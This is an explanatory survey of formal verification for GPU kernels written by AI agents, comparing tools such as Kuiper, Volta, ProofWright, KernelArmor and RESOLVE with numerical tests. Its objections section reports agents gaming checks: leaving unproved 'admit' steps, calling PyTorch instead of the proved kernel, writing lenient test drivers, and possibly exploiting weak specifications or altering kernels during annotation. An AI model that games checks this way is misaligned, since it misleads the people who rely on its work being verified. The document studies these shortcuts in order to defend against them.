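### A hundred proved kernels

Martínez and Sorensen had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write Kuiper kernels for all 100 level-1 tasks in KernelBench. An agent first wrote a kernel without a full specification and ran it through KernelBench's tests. The agent wrote the specification and the proof only after the kernel passed. If the verifier rejected the proof, it reported which step had failed, and the agent tried again.

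The agents completed all 100 tasks, and every kernel also passes KernelBench's check at a tolerance of 10^-4. A person planned the work, reviewed the results and helped when an agent got stuck, but the agents wrote almost all the code and proofs.

According to the paper's text, 14 kernels have exact specifications, which fully determine the floating-point output, and the other 86 have approximate ones. But the paper's task-by-task list marks 22 as exact. Simple operations such as ReLU and the maximum of a row clearly belong in that group, because they involve no rounding. The list also marks tanh and GELU as exact, although a computer usually has to round their true values, so for them "exact" presumably means that the output matches a particular floating-point formula.

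#### What "approximate" leaves out

Matrix products, convolutions, softmax and normalisations all have approximate specifications. These use a relation, written ≈, between a floating-point number and the real number it stands for. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) gives the main rule for this relation, which is that if x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then x + y ≈ r + s, where the first addition rounds and the second is exact. Similar rules cover other arithmetic and functions such as the exponential.

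The rule is meant to make the order of addition irrelevant, and it does. In bf16, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 or 258 depending on the order, and Kuiper can prove that both results approximate 258. But the relation puts no limit on the error and applies to numbers of any precision, so a kernel that adds a million terms in bf16 can satisfy the same specification as one that adds them in fp32.

When the agents replaced the rejected matrix-vector kernel with one that uses Kahan summation, the error shrank but the specification did not change. Both kernels count as correct under the proof, so only a numerical test can show whether either is accurate enough for its user.

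The approximate specifications are very strict in another respect. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues give the example of two kernels that replace e^x with a polynomial, one of degree 10 and the other of degree 11. Their outputs may be almost identical, but Kuiper cannot prove the kernels equivalent because the polynomials are different functions of the real numbers.

### Proofs about existing kernels

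Kuiper requires the agent to write in a special language. Two other systems check kernels written in the usual ones.

#### Volta

Volta, which Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues present in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025), compares a candidate with a reference after the compiler has turned both into PTX, NVIDIA's assembly language. It runs each program with symbols in place of numbers. For a softmax over four entries, the first output of a simple reference is the expression

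e^(x₀) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃)).

A faster kernel that subtracts the largest entry M gives a longer expression with terms such as e^(x₀ − M). Volta rewrites this expression and the reference's in a standard form, then checks whether they are equal for all real numbers.

During execution, Volta records which thread reads or writes each memory location between barriers, and so detects threads that interfere with each other. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if Volta finds no interference in one order of execution, every other order gives the same result, so Volta has to run only one.

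Volta took less than three minutes on every benchmark. It proved that a convolution kernel, which language models had optimised over 13 rounds, was equivalent to a plain version, and it did the same for three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code. It also rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three rely on a kind of automatic synchronisation that NVIDIA later abandoned.

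Its guarantee has several limits:

- Volta handles only fixed shapes. It refuses any kernel whose branches or memory addresses depend on the input values, which excludes sorting but also most hidden triggers.
- It compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the others behave alike. A fault that occurs only in the second block would escape it.
- It does not support square roots, which RMSNorm and similar operations need.
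- It treats conversions between number formats as if they changed nothing, so it cannot detect an extra rounding to bf16.

The softmax example shows that a proof over the real numbers can miss overflow. The simple reference doesn't subtract the largest entry, so it can overflow where the faster kernel does not. Volta correctly reports that the two are equal over the real numbers, but a user who replaced the faster kernel with the reference would get NaN on some inputs.

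#### ProofWright

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to add annotations to CUDA code, stating which thread may read or write each memory location. The VerCors verifier then checks these annotations. Writing to a location requires full permission and reading requires a share of it, and the shares for one location can never add up to more than the whole. If the proof succeeds, no thread can access memory outside its tensors or interfere with another thread.

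Of 100 level-1 kernels written by Claude Sonnet 4, ProofWright proved 74 safe in this sense. For another 17, the annotations seemed reasonable, but the solver VerCors relies on failed to finish the proof. Small changes to a program can make such solvers fail, even when the program is correct. The model could not find suitable annotations for the remaining nine.

Proofs of this kind can find faults that depend on the shape of the input. GPT-4.1 wrote a sigmoid kernel in which several threads write the same final entries if the input's length is not a multiple of four. The kernel passed repeated tests, and NVIDIA's tool for detecting such conflicts also missed the fault.

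A memory-safe kernel can still compute the wrong numbers. To check the numbers, ProofWright translates the PyTorch reference into a formula in Rocq, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The model writes a second formula that is meant to describe the CUDA kernel, proves that the two formulas are equivalent, and turns the result into annotations for VerCors. This worked for 14 of the 100 kernels, and all 14 compute each output entry in a separate thread. Sums and other operations that combine the work of many threads were too hard.

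*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) extends the safety proofs to features that fast kernels use, such as matrix units. It proved 89 of the same 100 kernels safe. Of 740 newer implementations, it proved only 11.4% safe and reported a potential bug in 78.6%.

More than half of those bugs are integer overflows when calculating a memory address. In one max-pooling kernel, the overflow requires a batch of more than 65,000 images with 32,768 channels each. Whether that is a fault depends on the contract. A contract that limits the dimensions, as the softmax contract does, would rule out many such cases.

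Kernels with safety proofs can be nearly as fast as those without if the agent receives the proof results as feedback. In 77 searches with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent could keep a new best kernel only if it passed KernelArmor's check. The resulting kernels were on average 99% as fast as those from searches without this rule. All 77 searches ended with a proved kernel, compared with only 12 without the rule.

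### Objections to relying on proofs

#### The specification may be weak or wrong

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. If the postcondition of a softmax kernel requires only that each row sum to one, a kernel that returns 1/N everywhere satisfies it. A precondition that no input can meet is even worse, because then every kernel satisfies the specification. An agent that writes both the kernel and the specification can use either flaw to pass.

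A specification can also contain the same mistake as the kernel. ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, and ProofWright's example of a numerical annotation is meant to express this. As printed, however, both the annotation and the kernel compute x + |x|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. This may be a misprint, but a verifier would find no mismatch between the code and the specification. Running the kernel once on x = 2 would expose the error.

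Vedadi Gargary and colleagues protect the specification by having agents write it from the reference alone, without seeing the candidate. The specification must also be *tight*, meaning it defines the output as a single function of the inputs over the real numbers. No automatic test for tightness exists yet, so the researchers checked each specification by hand.

#### The agent may skip part of the proof

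Proof languages usually have a command, called `admit` in F*, that accepts a statement without proof. It is useful while a proof is unfinished, but an agent can leave it in, and the verifier will then accept anything. Martínez and Sorensen search the text of every kernel for `admit` and similar commands. F*'s built-in report is more thorough, but it also lists many harmless assumptions.

The researchers' published kernels still contain a few statements admitted without proof, about which data is visible to which parts of the GPU. They disclose this and consider the missing proofs tedious rather than doubtful. The agents also tried cruder shortcuts, such as calling PyTorch instead of the proved kernel or writing their own lenient test drivers, so the researchers had to forbid these explicitly and review the surrounding code.

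A language model that adds annotations to an existing kernel could quietly change the kernel itself. KernelArmor guards against this by deleting the annotations and checking that every remaining byte matches the original.

#### The tools may have bugs

A proof's *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold. For Kuiper, this includes the verifier and its solver, the translator to CUDA, NVIDIA's compiler, the assumptions about how the GPU behaves, and the small pieces of unproved code that connect each kernel to PyTorch.

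The proof does not cover all of a kernel's behaviour. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on a competing system, points out that Kuiper does not fully model barriers. A proved kernel could therefore still hang, with threads waiting for each other forever.

Martínez and Sorensen accept that the proof tools have had bugs, but argue that all kernels share these tools, so each fix benefits every later proof, whereas each benchmark has its own tolerances and test code that can be wrong. This is a good reason to use proofs, but it does not justify skipping a test run on the actual GPU.

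#### Proofs take time and may cost speed

Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues found that Kuiper programs can match the performance of handwritten CUDA. The agents' 100 kernels do not, because the researchers put correctness first. Another objection, made in the thesis, is that Kuiper requires a proof of the fully optimised program, so each new optimisation adds proof work.

People still had to do a substantial part of the work, mainly designing the reusable components that the individual proofs use. Once those existed, a typical task took 60 to 150 lines.

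#### Reviewing once and reusing

The main reply to these objections is that a specification is much shorter than the kernel it describes. A person can review it once and then use it for every later version of the kernel, however complicated. The agents' proofs for four loss functions show that work on one proof can also save work on later ones. All four functions apply a formula to each pair of entries, add up the results and adjust the total. After an agent had finished the proof for the first, mean squared error, the other three took about 60 lines each.

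The reply works best for standard operations, where many kernels share a specification. A newly invented operation needs a new specification, which nobody has reviewed before. But the operation's owner has to write and check a reference anyway, and a specification contains much the same information. The extra work is mostly the proof, which an agent can write and a verifier can check.

### How proofs, tolerances and tests divide the work

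RESOLVE, by Vedadi Gargary and colleagues, uses tests where an exact comparison is possible and a proof where it is not. It first runs the candidate repeatedly on the same input, delaying some of its memory operations, and checks that the output bits never change. An agent then rewrites the candidate and the reference as simpler programs with as little parallelism as possible. Each simpler program must return the same bits as its original in every test. Finally, agents translate both simpler programs into Kuiper and prove that they meet the same specification.

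The first stage is fairly quick, taking a median of about a minute and a half per kernel. It caught 92 of 143 kernels with a deliberate synchronisation fault. Of the 51 it missed, 31 had faults that never affect the output. In the other 20, the conflict was between threads that run in lockstep, where the tool cannot insert a useful delay. This stage also exposed two generated kernels that had passed KernelBench's tests despite containing no computation.

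Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took 14 level-1 kernels through all the stages and completed the proof for 11. Of the other three, two used instructions that Kuiper does not yet support. The third was a sigmoid that replaced the exponential with a polynomial, and whether that is acceptable can only be judged against a tolerance.

RESOLVE works for kernels in any language, but it relies on tests to connect the original kernel to the proof. If a kernel has a hidden trigger that no test sets off, the agent's simpler version may omit the trigger, and the proof then covers a program without it. A kernel written directly in Kuiper does not have this problem.

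According to Driscoll and colleagues, also proving a limit on the rounding error would do little to remove the need for numerical tests. When a kernel may reorder its additions, the worst-case error over all inputs is so large that it is no guide to the error in ordinary use. A derived tolerance avoids this problem because it is calculated separately for each test input.

| Question | Most suitable method | What it leaves open |
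|---|---|---|
| Does the kernel compute the right formula for every permitted input? | Proof over the real numbers | Rounding and overflow |
| Is the result accurate enough? | Derived tolerance and a float64 reference | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Do threads interfere or access the wrong memory? | Safety proof, or repeated runs with delays | Features the verifier does not model, or rare orders of execution |
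| Does the specification describe the intended operation? | Human review and a few worked examples | Mistakes that the reviewer also makes |
| Do the translator, compiler and GPU work as assumed? | Tests on the target machine | Other machines and later software |

Proving a kernel correct takes much longer than testing it. RESOLVE needed a median of 143 minutes and 5.7 million input tokens per kernel, while numoracle can check a kernel on 20 inputs in half a second. An agent that tries hundreds of candidates should therefore test them all and attempt a proof only for the one it selects, as part of the final retest.

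A failed proof does not show that the winning kernel is wrong. The solver may have stopped without an answer, or the kernel may use an instruction that the verifier does not support, so the owner should record the result as inconclusive. If the verifier also produces a possible counterexample, the harness can run the kernel on that input. If the kernel does fail and the input is permitted, that is enough to reject the kernel.
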